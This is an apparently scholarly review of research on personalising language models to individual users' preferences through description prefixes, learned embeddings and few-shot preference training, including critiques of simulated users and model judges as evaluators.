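Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels 78% of the time. If they were choosing between two responses, guessing would have produced 50% agreement. If GPT-4 and the annotators were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, 78% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, though, because both know the people whose preferences they are judging only by reputation. Tang and colleagues expect GPT-4 to match a person judging on somebody else's behalf, and they cite earlier work in which it was less reliable as a substitute for the person concerned.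 They claim only that the presumed preferences should be consistent, not that the dataset represents its subjects faithfully.

### Eight prefixes, and how much they contain

| Prefix | What the model receives | Available for people who aren't famous? |
|---|---|---|
| None | The question alone | Yes |
| Tag | A unique string of characters for each person | Yes, but it is uninformative for a new user |
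| Name | The person's name | No |
| Examples | Two of the person's questions with the preferred responses | Yes |
| Description by Zephyr | Two paragraphs inferred from four examples | Yes |
| Description by GPT-4 | Two paragraphs inferred from examples, with the name withheld | Yes |
| Reference description | Two paragraphs that GPT-4 wrote knowing the name | No |
| Learned embedding | Numbers that a separate network computes from preference pairs | Yes |

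The example prefixes omit the rejected responses because adding them made no difference in preliminary tests. The reference description is an upper bound, showing how well a model could do with almost perfectly inferred preferences. The researchers considered using the opening paragraph of each person's Wikipedia page as the reference description, but found GPT-4's descriptions more useful for personalisation.

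To find out how much information the inferred descriptions contained, the researchers compared them with the reference descriptions using ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words two texts share. GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.29 against the reference for the right person and 0.26 against the reference for a random person in the dataset. Zephyr's scored 0.23 and 0.22. By this measure, Zephyr's descriptions fit a random person almost as well as the right one.

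ROUGE-1 is a poor measure of how personal a description is because it counts shared words. "Avoids meat" and "is a vegetarian" have no word in common, while most descriptions share phrases about valuing clear and thoughtful answers. The reference descriptions of two different people scored 0.33 against each other. The small differences therefore don't prove that the descriptions contained almost nothing personal, and the later results suggest that GPT-4's contained enough to be useful. GPT-4's descriptions averaged 209 words, compared with 264 for Zephyr's and 536 for the raw examples.

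### Prompting and separate adapters

The researchers tried the prefixes with three methods. For plain prompting, they gave Zephyr the prefix without further training. For personal models, they used DPO to train a separate adapter for each person. For the shared model, they trained one adapter on many people's pairs, with each person's prefix before the question.

Their main measure was how often a model ranked a test pair correctly. They averaged the probability the model assigned to each response over its tokens (words or parts of words), and counted the ranking as correct if the preferred response had the higher average. Random guessing would be right half the time. They used averages because a text's total probability shrinks with each additional token, so comparing totals would favour short responses.

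Plain prompting had little effect. On ten people from the politics and diet axes, prefixes improved Zephyr's accuracy somewhat on divergent questions but lowered it on personal ones. The reference description helped most, and the name helped only slightly. Neither helped the people for whom Zephyr did worst. Examples and Zephyr's own descriptions helped a little, but adding more examples didn't reliably help more. Results were similar for four other models when the researchers retrieved examples for each request.

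Personal models did much better on the people they had trained on, especially on divergent questions. For this method, the researchers also tested each model on the other nine people. Accuracy on divergent questions didn't carry over to them at all, even when the model received the reference description of the new person. Training on one person's pairs doesn't reward a model for using a description, because the same person chose the better response every time.

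On personal questions, however, the personal models improved for people they had never trained on. Tang and colleagues conclude that the questions and the preferred responses are correlated. For example, a hypothetical user who asks how to organise a rally for cheaper medicines has already revealed much about the answer they want. A model can therefore do well on personal questions without any other information about the user, so the divergent questions are the better test of a prefix.

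### One shared model for everybody

For the shared model, the researchers divided the 50 people into five groups of ten, spread across the axes. They trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been tested. Each time, the model was tested on people it had not been trained on, though it still needed a few of their choices to build the prefix.

Without a prefix, the shared model did little better than Zephyr on divergent questions, as expected when the training pairs contradict each other. The tag gave similar results, even for people whose pairs were in the training data. A model could in principle memorise what each tag's owner prefers, but 100 pairs per person were apparently too few. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model links preferences to a prefix more efficiently when it is meaningful text.

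Among prefixes that would be available for ordinary users, GPT-4's descriptions worked best, followed by Zephyr's descriptions and then the raw examples. The name and the reference description did better still, although the name had barely helped under plain prompting. Zephyr's initial training data presumably included information about many of these people, but the model seems to have needed preference tuning to use that information when choosing a response.

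The learned embedding did surprisingly well on personal questions and poorly on divergent ones. The researchers explain this by suggesting that embeddings capture topics better than opposition. For example, the embeddings of "I like lamps" and "I don't like lamps" are close together. If so, a model could learn from an embedding that somebody cares about politics but not clearly which side they are on, whereas a written description states this directly.

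With a good prefix, the shared model also outperformed both plain prompting and the personal models, including on people whose pairs were in its training data. Each personal model was trained on only 100 pairs, whereas the shared model was trained on 4,000, and most of what it learned about reading descriptions could apply to anyone. Four other models of different sizes showed a similar trend, although they hadn't written the responses in the dataset.

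The people in the test group weren't entirely new to the model. Other people from the same axis were in the training data, so the model had already learned, for example, what vegetarians and meat-eaters disagree about. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with an entire axis left out of training. The results were similar for most axes, but the model had difficulty with politics and family. This fits Kang's condition that training users must differ in the ways that will matter to later users, though the experiment did not test it.

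### What the comparison implies about active prefixes

These results favour active prefixes, but Zephyr's descriptions drew on four examples and the example prefix contained only two. The researchers chose two because that number worked well and kept the prefix short, and more examples hadn't reliably helped under plain prompting. Still, the extra examples could account for part of the descriptions' advantage.

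GPT-4's descriptions have the further advantage of being written by a larger model. A description can't contain more evidence about a user than the examples it was based on. It can only make that evidence easier to use, or add what the writer knows about people in general. A large model probably does both better than a small one. The gap between GPT-4's descriptions and Zephyr's therefore measures the writer's skill. The gap between Zephyr's descriptions and the examples comes closer to measuring the benefit of writing a description at all.

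GPT-4 may also have recognised some of its subjects. Tang and colleagues assume that the findings extend to people who aren't famous because GPT-4 never saw the names when it inferred these descriptions. But four questions about running for the Senate from Vermont would identify Bernie Sanders fairly well (again, an invented case). If GPT-4 guessed the person, its description could include facts that weren't in the examples, which it couldn't do for an ordinary user. Repeating the experiment with unknown people, or checking whether GPT-4 can name the person from the examples, would settle this.

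In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also tried to teach the shared model to make the inference itself. In addition to its usual training on preference pairs, they trained it to prefer GPT-4's description of the right person to a description of the wrong one, but this brought little improvement. In the version that worked best, a developer would use a large model to write descriptions as input for a small model. This takes little extra compute if the system writes each description once and reuses it, but the small model then depends on inferences it can't make itself.

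### The written answers

A model that ranks two finished responses correctly may still write poor ones. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found that a personalised reward model's ranking accuracy predicts very poorly how well it will steer generation. Their result concerns reward models that score text while a language model is writing it. Tang and colleagues' shared model has no separate reward model, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it is a good reason to examine the shared model's answers themselves.

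Tang and colleagues did so with one personal and one divergent question for each of the 50 people. Zephyr and the shared model answered each question with and without GPT-4's description of the person, and the shared model had not trained on that person. GPT-4 then judged which of two answers the person would prefer. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the answers in each row won:

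| Answers from | Against Zephyr, no prefix | Against Zephyr with prefix | Against shared model, no prefix | Against shared model with prefix | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, no prefix | – | 55 | 53 | 36 | 48 |
| Zephyr with prefix | 45 | – | 38 | 42 | 42 |
| Shared model, no prefix | 47 | 62 | – | 32 | 47 |
| Shared model with prefix | 64 | 58 | 68 | – | 63 |

The shared model won 63% of its comparisons on average with the prefix and 47% without it, about the same as the original Zephyr's 48%. Training therefore brought no gain when the model answered without a description, and adding a description without the training brought no gain either. In the most direct comparison, between the shared model's answers with and without the prefix and with nothing else changed, the prefixed answers won 68% of the time.

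With 100 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of plus or minus nine or ten points. The 64% and 68% win rates are clearly better than chance, but the 58% against Zephyr with a prefix and the 55% to 45% result between Zephyr without and with a prefix are not. The claim that prompting made Zephyr's answers worse therefore depends mainly on the prefixed Zephyr's weaker results against the unprefixed shared model. Even with a 64% win rate, GPT-4 judged in more than a third of comparisons that the person would prefer the answer from a model that had no information about them.

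### More even gains across people

Average accuracy can improve even if the people the model served badly gain nothing. To check for this, the researchers compared each person's accuracy under the original Zephyr, without a prefix, with their accuracy under the shared model, which had not trained on that person. A strong correlation means that people who started with poor accuracy also ended with poor accuracy. Better inferred prefixes weakened the correlation, which was strongest with raw examples, weaker with Zephyr's descriptions and weaker still with GPT-4's. The name and the learned embedding gave the most even results.

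A calculation with invented figures shows why a better prefix could have this effect. Suppose a model without useful information ranks 40% of one person's pairs correctly and 70% of another's, because its default preferences happen to resemble the second person's. Suppose also that when a prefix settles a choice, the model gets it right 90% of the time for either person. If the prefix settles a fifth of the choices, accuracy rises to 50% and 74%, and the gap narrows from 30 points to 24. If it settles four fifths, accuracy rises to 80% and 86%, and the gap narrows to 6 points, because the model relies on its defaults for only a fifth of the choices.

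However, correlation is an imperfect measure of fairness. Suppose three people start at 40%, 50% and 60%. If they end at 90%, 40% and 90%, the correlation is zero, although the second person is now worse off than before and far behind the others. If they end at 79%, 80% and 81%, the correlation is perfect, although all three are within two points of each other. Results can also be even across people without being good. The learned embedding, for example, did poorly on the divergent questions.

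The abstract of the revised version also claims that better active prefixes produce more contextually faithful models, which presumably means models whose answers stay closer to what the prefix contains. It further claims that these prefixes reduce systematic biases across protected attributes, such as sex, race or religion. It gives no figures for either claim. The claim about bias goes further than the correlations just described, which compare individuals and could improve even if, for instance, the women in the dataset remained worse off than the men. Many such groups would also have only a handful of members in a dataset of 50 people, so only a large difference would stand out from chance.

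### The cost on general tasks

An alignment tax occurs when preference tuning makes a model worse at tasks the tuning didn't target. Tang and colleagues measured this with standard tests. They tested reasoning with ARC, a set of school science questions, and PIQA, which covers physical common sense. They tested factual accuracy with TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For safety, they tested whether the model favoured refusal over compliance for dangerous or offensive requests. They ran these tests on the shared model with GPT-4's descriptions of people from three axes: sports, AI professors and politics.

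Reasoning scores fell with every person's description, even the AI professors'. The researchers suspect that the training questions called for facts more often than for reasoning. Safety and factual accuracy improved with every description, probably because the model picked up some of GPT-4's general standards from its labels. If the model learned from these labels to refuse dangerous requests whoever was asking, the labels contained GPT-4's own preferences as well as the presumed preferences of the 50 people.

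Scores also varied by up to 10% depending on the person described. The correct answer to a school science question is the same for a politician and an athlete, so in these tests a description could only distract the model or have no effect.

When the researchers removed the prefix, the shared model's scores returned close to those of the original Zephyr. Most of the drop in scores therefore seems to come from the presence of the description rather than from permanent damage in training. The researchers propose that a provider leave the prefix out when a request doesn't call for personalisation, such as one about an objective truth. This is easy to do with text, because the same model can answer with or without it. But removing the prefix also removes its benefit, as the unprefixed model's 47% win rate shows, so the provider has to identify correctly which requests need it.

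Deciding when a system should use the prefix can be difficult. "Is coffee good for you?" looks like a question about objective facts, and a system that dropped the prefix for such questions would miss that the user has high blood pressure. Checking whether anything in the prefix should change the answer would make more sense, but the system has to read the prefix to do that. Tang and colleagues didn't build or test a way of making this decision. They suggest that later work could use prefixes with different levels of detail, which might allow a system to keep the medical fact and omit the user's taste in films.

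They also see removing the prefix as a partial safeguard against the harms of personalisation. A model that learns to give people the answers they prefer may tell them what they already believe, and may produce something dangerous for a user with an extreme ideology. Since a provider might not recognise every such case, they recommend a hard limit on how far personalisation can change a model's behaviour, perhaps using the KL penalty already used in preference tuning.

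### GPT-4's several roles and the choice of people

GPT-4 proposed the people, wrote the questions, labelled the preferences, wrote the best of the widely available prefixes and judged the final answers. Tang and colleagues reply that using GPT-4 as both labeller and writer gave the shared model no shortcut for predicting preferences, so the improvement must come from better prefixes. They are probably right that the descriptions didn't leak the labels, since GPT-4 inferred them from separate training examples. But if GPT-4 exaggerates Bernie Sanders's preferences, the exaggeration will shape the labels, the description and the verdict, and a model that learns to reproduce it will score well, just as it could with a leak. The 78% agreement with human annotators limits how unusual GPT-4's portrayals can be, but the annotators may have had the same public image in mind.

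This matters more here because GPT-4 chose each person to exemplify a category. A model could therefore do well on many of the divergent questions by working out the category and applying what is typical of it. Most users aren't such clear examples of liberals or vegetarians. Someone who votes for the left, hunts at weekends and distrusts doctors would be a harder test of whether a description captures the individual, but the dataset offers few ways to run that test.

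It also covers only some of the preferences that matter in ordinary use. The procedure for generating varied responses changed their content but mostly not their style, so the results show little about users who differ over length, tone or level of detail. All four responses to a question might also be bad, in which case the label only marks the least bad one. The labels are also fixed, so they don't reflect changes in people's preferences.

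The models in the study have one to eight billion parameters, according to the revised abstract, and the poor results of plain prompting may not extend to larger models. GPT-4 produced the dataset's labels through plain prompting, choosing between responses on behalf of a person it had information about, without any training on that person's choices. Anyone who accepts those labels as good enough to train on also accepts that prompting works for a sufficiently capable model, at least when the task is to choose between finished responses for a famous person.

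## Other training experiments and whether their gains reach real users

Tang and colleagues trained and tested their models on the preferences GPT-4 predicted for fifty famous people. Other researchers have used different information about users, including possible reasons for liking a response, a few of the user's own choices, forum posts, and summaries of long histories. Most still had to simulate the users, because few datasets contain many choices by one person. In three of the studies, people also judged the answers.

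### Inferring who would want each response

*Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that someone might reasonably prefer the response that lost a preference comparison. In its example, a user asks about taking brownies to a cake sale. Most people would choose the direct answer, but a practical person might prefer the one that also explains how to package the brownies.

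Their first step is persona inference. A language model reads a prompt and its two responses, one chosen and one rejected. For each response, it writes a one-sentence persona of a user who would prefer it, in the form "The user is [attribute] and prefers [explanation]". The researchers asked for needs, interests and personality rather than attributes such as race, to limit stereotyping.

GPT-4o checked the personas by reading each one and picking the response that such a user would prefer. With personas written by Llama-3.1-405B, it picked the intended response 91% of the time, and its judgements agreed with those of three PhD students 90% of the time. The students also rated 80 personas. They found both those inferred from chosen responses and those inferred from rejected responses plausible, but expected the latter to describe slightly fewer people. These ratings support the claim that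 rejected responses can serve uncommon but legitimate needs, but they don't show that any annotator chose a response for the inferred reason.

In the second step, persona tailoring, the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, adding to each prompt the persona inferred from the chosen response. They left out the rejected responses' personas, which had helped little in training, probably because the rejected responses were worse on average. At test time, they gave the same personas to this model and to one trained with DPO on the same data without personas. Some test personas came from the most similar training prompt, since a persona inferred from the test response could reveal the answer.

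Another language model, Prometheus, judged which answer suited the persona better and which was the better answer in general. If $p$ and $q$ are the shares of these comparisons that the persona-trained model won, ignoring ties, the researchers' combined measure simplifies to

$$\Delta PQ = p + q - 1.$$

A score of zero means that the two models are equally good. The average was 23.7% for personas from rejected responses and 13.4% for personas from chosen ones, equivalent to win rates of about 62% and 57%. The persona-trained model had seen only personas from chosen responses, the common kind, in training, so it had learned something about using descriptions that carried over to less common needs. The advantage for uncommon needs was largest on Anthropic's dialogue data, but in two of the five comparisons the gain was larger for common needs.

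Eight students then wrote 144 personas and rated both models' answers. On queries from one dataset, the persona-trained model's answers were significantly more personalised and answered the question equally well. On the Anthropic queries, the improvement was minor. Since the students stated their needs in the prefix, their ratings measure how well the model follows a description, not whether it can discover needs the user hasn't described. The model also followed irrelevant, sensitive or adversarial personas that it should have ignored, and could produce inaccurate or biased text as a result.

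### Learning to read a handful of choices

*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to work out what a user wants from a few of their choices. Each training step draws one user, places several of that user's labelled preference pairs before a new prompt, and trains the model to favour the response that user preferred. Because the user changes from step to step, the model has to learn how earlier choices predict later ones, not just one person's taste. The researchers describe this as meta-learning.

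With $p$ for the earlier choices, their preferred loss, called IPO, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x,p)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x,p)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The IPO loss contains the same two log ratios as the DPO loss. The DPO loss always decreases as the gap between them grows, while the IPO loss is lowest when the gap is $1/(2\beta)$. Eight choices between two responses carry at most eight bits of information, so they can distinguish at most 256 kinds of user.

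In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user and then answers using both the choices and the description. Tang and colleagues had little success teaching a small model to infer the description. Singh and colleagues trained their model on descriptions it had written itself, preferring whichever was closer in meaning to the true description, which may be why their method worked better.

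They generated over a million synthetic preferences. For Roleplay, their general question-answering task, they started with 1,500 personas based on age, gender and location. These had too little detail to settle many choices, so the same persona might prefer a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. When a persona gave no clear basis for choosing, the labelling model picked a response at random and added a detail to the persona that would justify the choice next time. The average entropy of the labels, a measure of their unpredictability, fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. For a single choice between two responses, these values correspond to splits of about 66 to 34 and 97 to 3.

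A model judge compared each method's answers with those of the original three-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method on the Roleplay task | Win rate with synthetic users |
|---|---|
| Prompting with a few choices | 63.2% |
| Learned embedding (VPL) | 67.3% |
| IPO | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
| Prompting with the true description | 90.9% |

The FSPO abstract reports a win rate of 87% with synthetic users and 70% with real ones, but the two figures cover different tasks. The 87% is an average over three domains, including one where the model tailors explanations to the user's level of education. In that domain, even prompting with a few of the user's choices won 81% to 92% of comparisons. The human study used only the model trained for Roleplay. Fifty participants labelled some preference pairs and then compared answers to 11 new questions. They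 preferred FSPO's answer to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to that of a model fine-tuned on responses from the dataset 72.3% of the time. The fairest comparison is therefore between the Roleplay win rate of 82.6% (or 90.3%) with synthetic users and 68.2% with real ones.

Part of the remaining gap may come from how Singh and colleagues built the synthetic users. They repaired the personas until their choices were consistent, and they discarded comparisons in which the judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. Real people can be indifferent or careless. If participants had picked the less suitable answer by accident 22% of the time, a true win rate of 82.6% would have appeared as 68.2%. The study can't distinguish such noise from answers that fit real people less well.

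The study also can't show how much of the 68.2% is due to personalisation. In the table, IPO, apparently trained without any user's earlier choices, beat the original model 72.4% of the time. Participants may have preferred FSPO's answers partly because preference tuning had made them better for everyone. Showing participants answers personalised for somebody else would separate the two effects. The questions were also limited to topics such as hobbies and travel, because the researchers deliberately avoided values and politics.

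### A learned embedding in place of text

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, also start from a few labelled pairs, but compress them into a list of numbers $z$. A language model first turns each prompt and response into numbers. A second network, the encoder, combines the user's pairs and produces a probability distribution over $z$. The reward model then scores a response as $r(x,y,z)$. For a user with labelled pairs $D_u$, training maximises

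$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's choices. The second penalises distributions $q$ that differ greatly from a fixed starting distribution $p(z)$, so the encoder should keep only information that improves the predictions.

Unlike a written description, the distribution also represents uncertainty about the user, which the system can use to select the most informative question. In simulated robot tasks, this method reached the same performance with half as many questions.

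Poddar and colleagues also had trouble with the scale of rewards, which comparisons don't determine. Different values of $z$ produced rewards of very different sizes, so it was hard to train one policy for everybody. They solved this by replacing each reward with the probability that the response beats a randomly drawn alternative, given $z$. This is in effect a separate Borda count for each inferred type of user.

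The simulated users in their language experiments were much simpler than people. Each consistently preferred the response with the higher score for one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two such users, accuracy rose from 49.8% for an ordinary reward model to 74.8% using GPT-2, and from 47.2% to 76.4% using Llama-2-7B. The researchers had removed the pairs on which the users agreed, so a single ranking for everyone could hardly do better than chance. With four users, accuracy rose only from 53.5% to 61.5%, even though the encoder only had to identify which of four rules a user followed.

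### Assembling users from forum posts

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, built a dataset of over 1.3 million examples, about 93% of them from Reddit. They defined 90 dimensions of preference, drawn from theories of personality and human needs, alignment research, and the interest tags of content platforms. A language model rated the replies to each post on these dimensions. The researchers then picked two contrasting replies and labeled one as preferred.

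They gave each example up to three kinds of information about its user. The first is 16 other posts with replies whose ratings resemble those of the preferred reply. The second is 16 preference pairs with a similar contrast. The third is a demographic description that a language model writes by comparing the two replies the trained model will later have to rank.

Despite the paper's title, each "user" is a collection of texts with similar ratings, not an individual. The Reddit data is anonymous, and the researchers grouped the texts regardless of who wrote them. The demographic attributes weren't self-reported either. The paper calls them self-reported in one place, but elsewhere describes the personas as inferred proxies.

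Li and colleagues trained two kinds of model. One receives the information directly as a prefix and is trained with DPO to favour the designated reply. For the other, a language model first uses the evidence to infer whether the user wants more or less of each quality, and the clear preferences become a short written prefix. This resembles the distinction between passive and active prefixes.

Their accuracy measure counts a success when a trained model favours the preferred reply by a wider margin than a reference model does, even if the trained model still ranks the other reply higher. On the researchers' own test set, the model with the direct prefix scored 91.4% with demographic descriptions, but 59.6% with past replies and 58.5% with past choices. The results with past replies and choices are more informative, because the descriptions came from the test pairs. However, those replies and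 choices were unusually helpful, because the researchers had selected them to agree with the preference being tested.

The other model scored 71.1% with all three kinds of information together, and 91.4% when the researchers gave it the correct preferences instead. It could therefore use stated preferences well, and mainly had trouble inferring them.

The researchers also used GPT-4 to compare their two models' written answers on the same test set with those of an ordinary Llama model. GPT-4 preferred the answers from the model with the direct prefix about 60% of the time, and those from the researchers' other model about 52% of the time. The researchers report that a human evaluation also favoured their models.

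More training data did not always improve results on outside benchmarks. When the training data grew from 7% of the dataset to all of it, the model with the direct prefix improved on the researchers' own test but fell from 76.7% to 68.2% on PRISM and from 76.5% to 63.3% on P-SOUPS. The model with inferred preferences rose from 76.6% to 81.7% on P-SOUPS. Earlier training on a million examples helped the models only slightly with unfamiliar preferences. After further training for two new dimensions, humour and pragmatism, both models scored just under 54%, compared with 51.8% for an ordinary Llama model given the same further training.

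### Fitting a profile to the task

Tang and colleagues suggested varying how much detail a prefix contains. Liu, Wu and colleagues tried a form of this in *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using long profiles that contain much that is irrelevant to any one request. In their example, the user's old college injury is relevant to her question, but her "community-oriented approach" is not.

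Their method improves the instructions for editing user profiles, without changing any model's weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes instructions for one kind of task, such as creative writing or predicting a product rating. The system follows them to edit 20 users' profiles, then has another model do the task using the edited profiles. Gemini receives the scores and typical failures and revises the instructions. After five rounds, the researchers keep the instructions that did best on a separate set of users.

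The edited profiles improved results in 33 of 39 combinations of 13 tasks and three models, and by 3.82 points on average, while keeping only 22.8% of the original text. Retrieving the passages that shared the most important words with the request scored 3.46 points lower on average than leaving the profile unedited. Word matching can miss a preference that is only indirectly relevant.

The same kind of editing didn't help every model. On questions about professional emails, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 46.7% to 59.2%, but Qwen3-8B fell from 39.2% to 37.7% and GPT-5-mini from 41.5% to 40.8%. On knowledge questions, GPT-5-mini fell from 75.2% to 73.6%. These losses are small enough to be chance. The editing failed more clearly when Gemini received feedback on five examples per round instead of 20. Only 4 of the 13 tasks improved, and the average fell slightly.

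Liu and colleagues also checked what the editing removed or invented. The original profiles supported 97.5% of the claims in the edited ones. However, only 34% of the preference evidence relevant to the test questions could be recovered from the original profiles, which Gemini had written from the users' full histories. Better editing can't restore the rest, because it was missing before the editing began.

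### From ranking responses to writing them

The results of Poddar and colleagues' language experiments, and most of Li and colleagues', are accuracies at ranking finished responses. Rezk and colleagues tested whether such accuracy leads to better writing when a personalised reward model guides a language model. At each step, the guided system considers the most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

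$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ is the candidate token, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $r_u$ is the reward model for user $u$, and $\lambda$ sets how much influence it has.

They first measured how well this combined score ranks finished responses. On a dataset of summaries, its accuracy correlated only weakly with that of the reward model alone, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.08 to 0.31. Of two randomly chosen methods, the one with the more accurate reward model also had the more accurate combined score 54% to about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On PRISM, a single reward model for everyone ranked 64.5% of new users' pairs correctly, while the best personalised one ranked 62.7% correctly.

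To test the writing itself, they had each system write titles for researchers' abstracts and scored each title by its word overlap (ROUGE-1) with the researcher's own. LoRE, in the table below, represents each user as a mixture of shared reward models.

| Method | Reward model accuracy | ROUGE-1, 0.5B model | ROUGE-1, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance or examples | – | 40.3 | 45.5 |
| One reward model for everyone | 85.0% | 41.4 | 46.0 |
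| LoRE | 65.6% | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 31.0 | 37.6 |
| Random examples from the user | – | 38.2 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples from the user | – | 40.0 | 48.9 |

The shared reward model and LoRE differ by almost 20 points in accuracy, yet the titles generated with them are equally close to the real ones. A prefix of the user's own examples beat every reward model with the larger model, but did slightly worse than no personalisation with the smallest. This simple baseline's advantage therefore depends on a model capable enough to use the examples, and in these tests it appeared at three billion parameters and above.

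Rezk and colleagues also show how an evaluation can mislead when the same reward model both guides the answers and scores them. When scored by the reward model that guided it, a non-personalised method called GenARM beat the unguided 7B model 99.8% of the time. But its titles were slightly less similar to the real ones, scoring 45.2 against the unguided model's 45.5.

In the title test, the rejected titles in the preference pairs came from other papers on similar topics, so a reward model could often identify the chosen title by the paper's subject rather than the author's style. A title may also suit its author while sharing few words with the one they chose. The author's example titles might have helped by showing the model what academic titles look like. Giving the model another author's titles would test this, but none of the baselines does so.

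The critique applies most directly to methods that use a reward model to guide generation. Balepur and colleagues and Singh and colleagues tuned the language model itself and evaluated its written answers, so the weak correlation doesn't cast the same doubt on their results. But tuning the model doesn't guarantee better writing. Rezk and colleagues included a personalised form of DPO that ranked 77.6% of pairs correctly, but the titles it generated scored only 40.7, compared with 40.3 for the untuned 0.5B model.

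Ranking may be more useful for choosing among complete answers. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) finds, across nine datasets, that a model's ordinary samples already include well-personalised answers, but general reward models identify few of them. A small network that takes the language model's internal states as input achieves most of the gain of far larger reward models fine-tuned for this task. It also matches personalised reward models without needing labelled preferences from each user. Rezk and colleagues had set aside ranking complete answers because generating many answers for each request takes too long.

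### What simulated users and model judges can establish

Simulated users are useful because the experimenter knows what they prefer. If Poddar and colleagues' system picks the less honest response for a user defined as preferring honesty, it has made a mistake, because the user's preference can't have changed. Experimenters can therefore use simulations to find a method's failures and test whether it can detect a certain kind of pattern, but not to establish whether real people's preferences follow that pattern or how much a person would value the result.

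*PRISM-X* (2026) describes a way to test whether GPT-4o can stand in for real users, by running the same experiment with both. GPT-4o receives each participant's demographic details and self-description. In one condition it ranks the participant's conversations with four models, and in the other it holds its own conversations before ranking them. If it did well only in the first condition, the problem would be how it behaves as a user rather than how it judges.

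Simulated users can make AI agents look either worse or better than they are with real users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) finds that on tasks where agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks with 60% success in simulation, they succeeded only 39% of the time with participants, so no single correction factor would fix both errors.

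Even a comparison between two simulated conditions can mislead. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) analyses these experiments as a problem of confounding. For instance, an experimenter might try to change only the answer a simulated user reads, from simple to technical, but the model might also simulate a user with more technical knowledge.

Model judges can also distort measured gains. Random errors in judging pull a win rate towards 50%, which makes a real improvement look smaller. Shared assumptions can make an improvement look larger, which is a risk in Tang and colleagues' experiment because GPT-4 had several roles. Singh and colleagues' synthetic tests have the same weakness, because models both labelled the preferences and judged the answers from the same descriptions.

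Newer models haven't solved this. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), even the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained on human ratings of personalised answers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with such ratings, similar to the stronger language-model judges. But trained human annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so the low correlation partly reflects how hard it is for people as well as models to judge what suits someone else.

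*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) compares model judges with users who had received personalised research reports. Interviews with these users revealed problems that the earlier automatic evaluation had missed. The researchers then gave four model judges information about each user and six worked examples, and asked them to predict whether the user had liked a given output. None of the judges did better than always answering "liked", which would have been right two thirds of the time.

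## How much a description of a person says about their preferences

Experimenters can define a simulated user so that every preference follows from the description, but real people's preferences may be only weakly related to their age, country or education. If so, even a model that used a profile perfectly would often guess wrong, because the profile leaves out most of what determines the person's choices.

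### How far people disagree about answers

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, the dataset of conversations that Tang and colleagues found too thin for training. Its 1,500 participants were English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. The British and American participants roughly match the census, but the whole sample skews White, Western and educated. Participants first gave their demographic details, described their values in their own words, and rated how much various qualities in a language model mattered to them. Each then held about six conversations: two on any topic, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider with a hidden scale from 1 to 100.

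The participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They agreed much less about whether it should reflect their own values, which they rated 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

Even the model that did best with the American sample got participants' highest rating only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others drawn at random, compared with 25% by chance. Rankings also varied by region. Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. But rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a good deal, so some of the regional differences could be due to chance.

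Identity had some influence on what people talked about. Kirk and colleagues tested for links between participants' characteristics and their topics, and 11% of the results were significant at a level that chance alone would reach about 1% of the time. For example, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people. Still, people from different backgrounds often asked nearly the same question, and even then they disagreed about the answers. One cluster of messages asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

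Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and chose one of four answers to each. Three of the answers expressed different values. For some prompts, one was traditional or religious, one secular and one balanced. For others, the answers contrasted self-expression with economic or physical security. The fourth answer was a Llama model's default response.

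In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the balanced answers, but a substantial share of people leaned clearly in each direction. A prefix that gave only the user's country would therefore leave most of the uncertainty about which way that user leans. Some of this spread must be noise, however, because each participant saw only about 14 prompts on these two contrasts, or seven per contrast if split evenly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average for someone who picked at random among the three answers would typically be about 0.15 from the middle.

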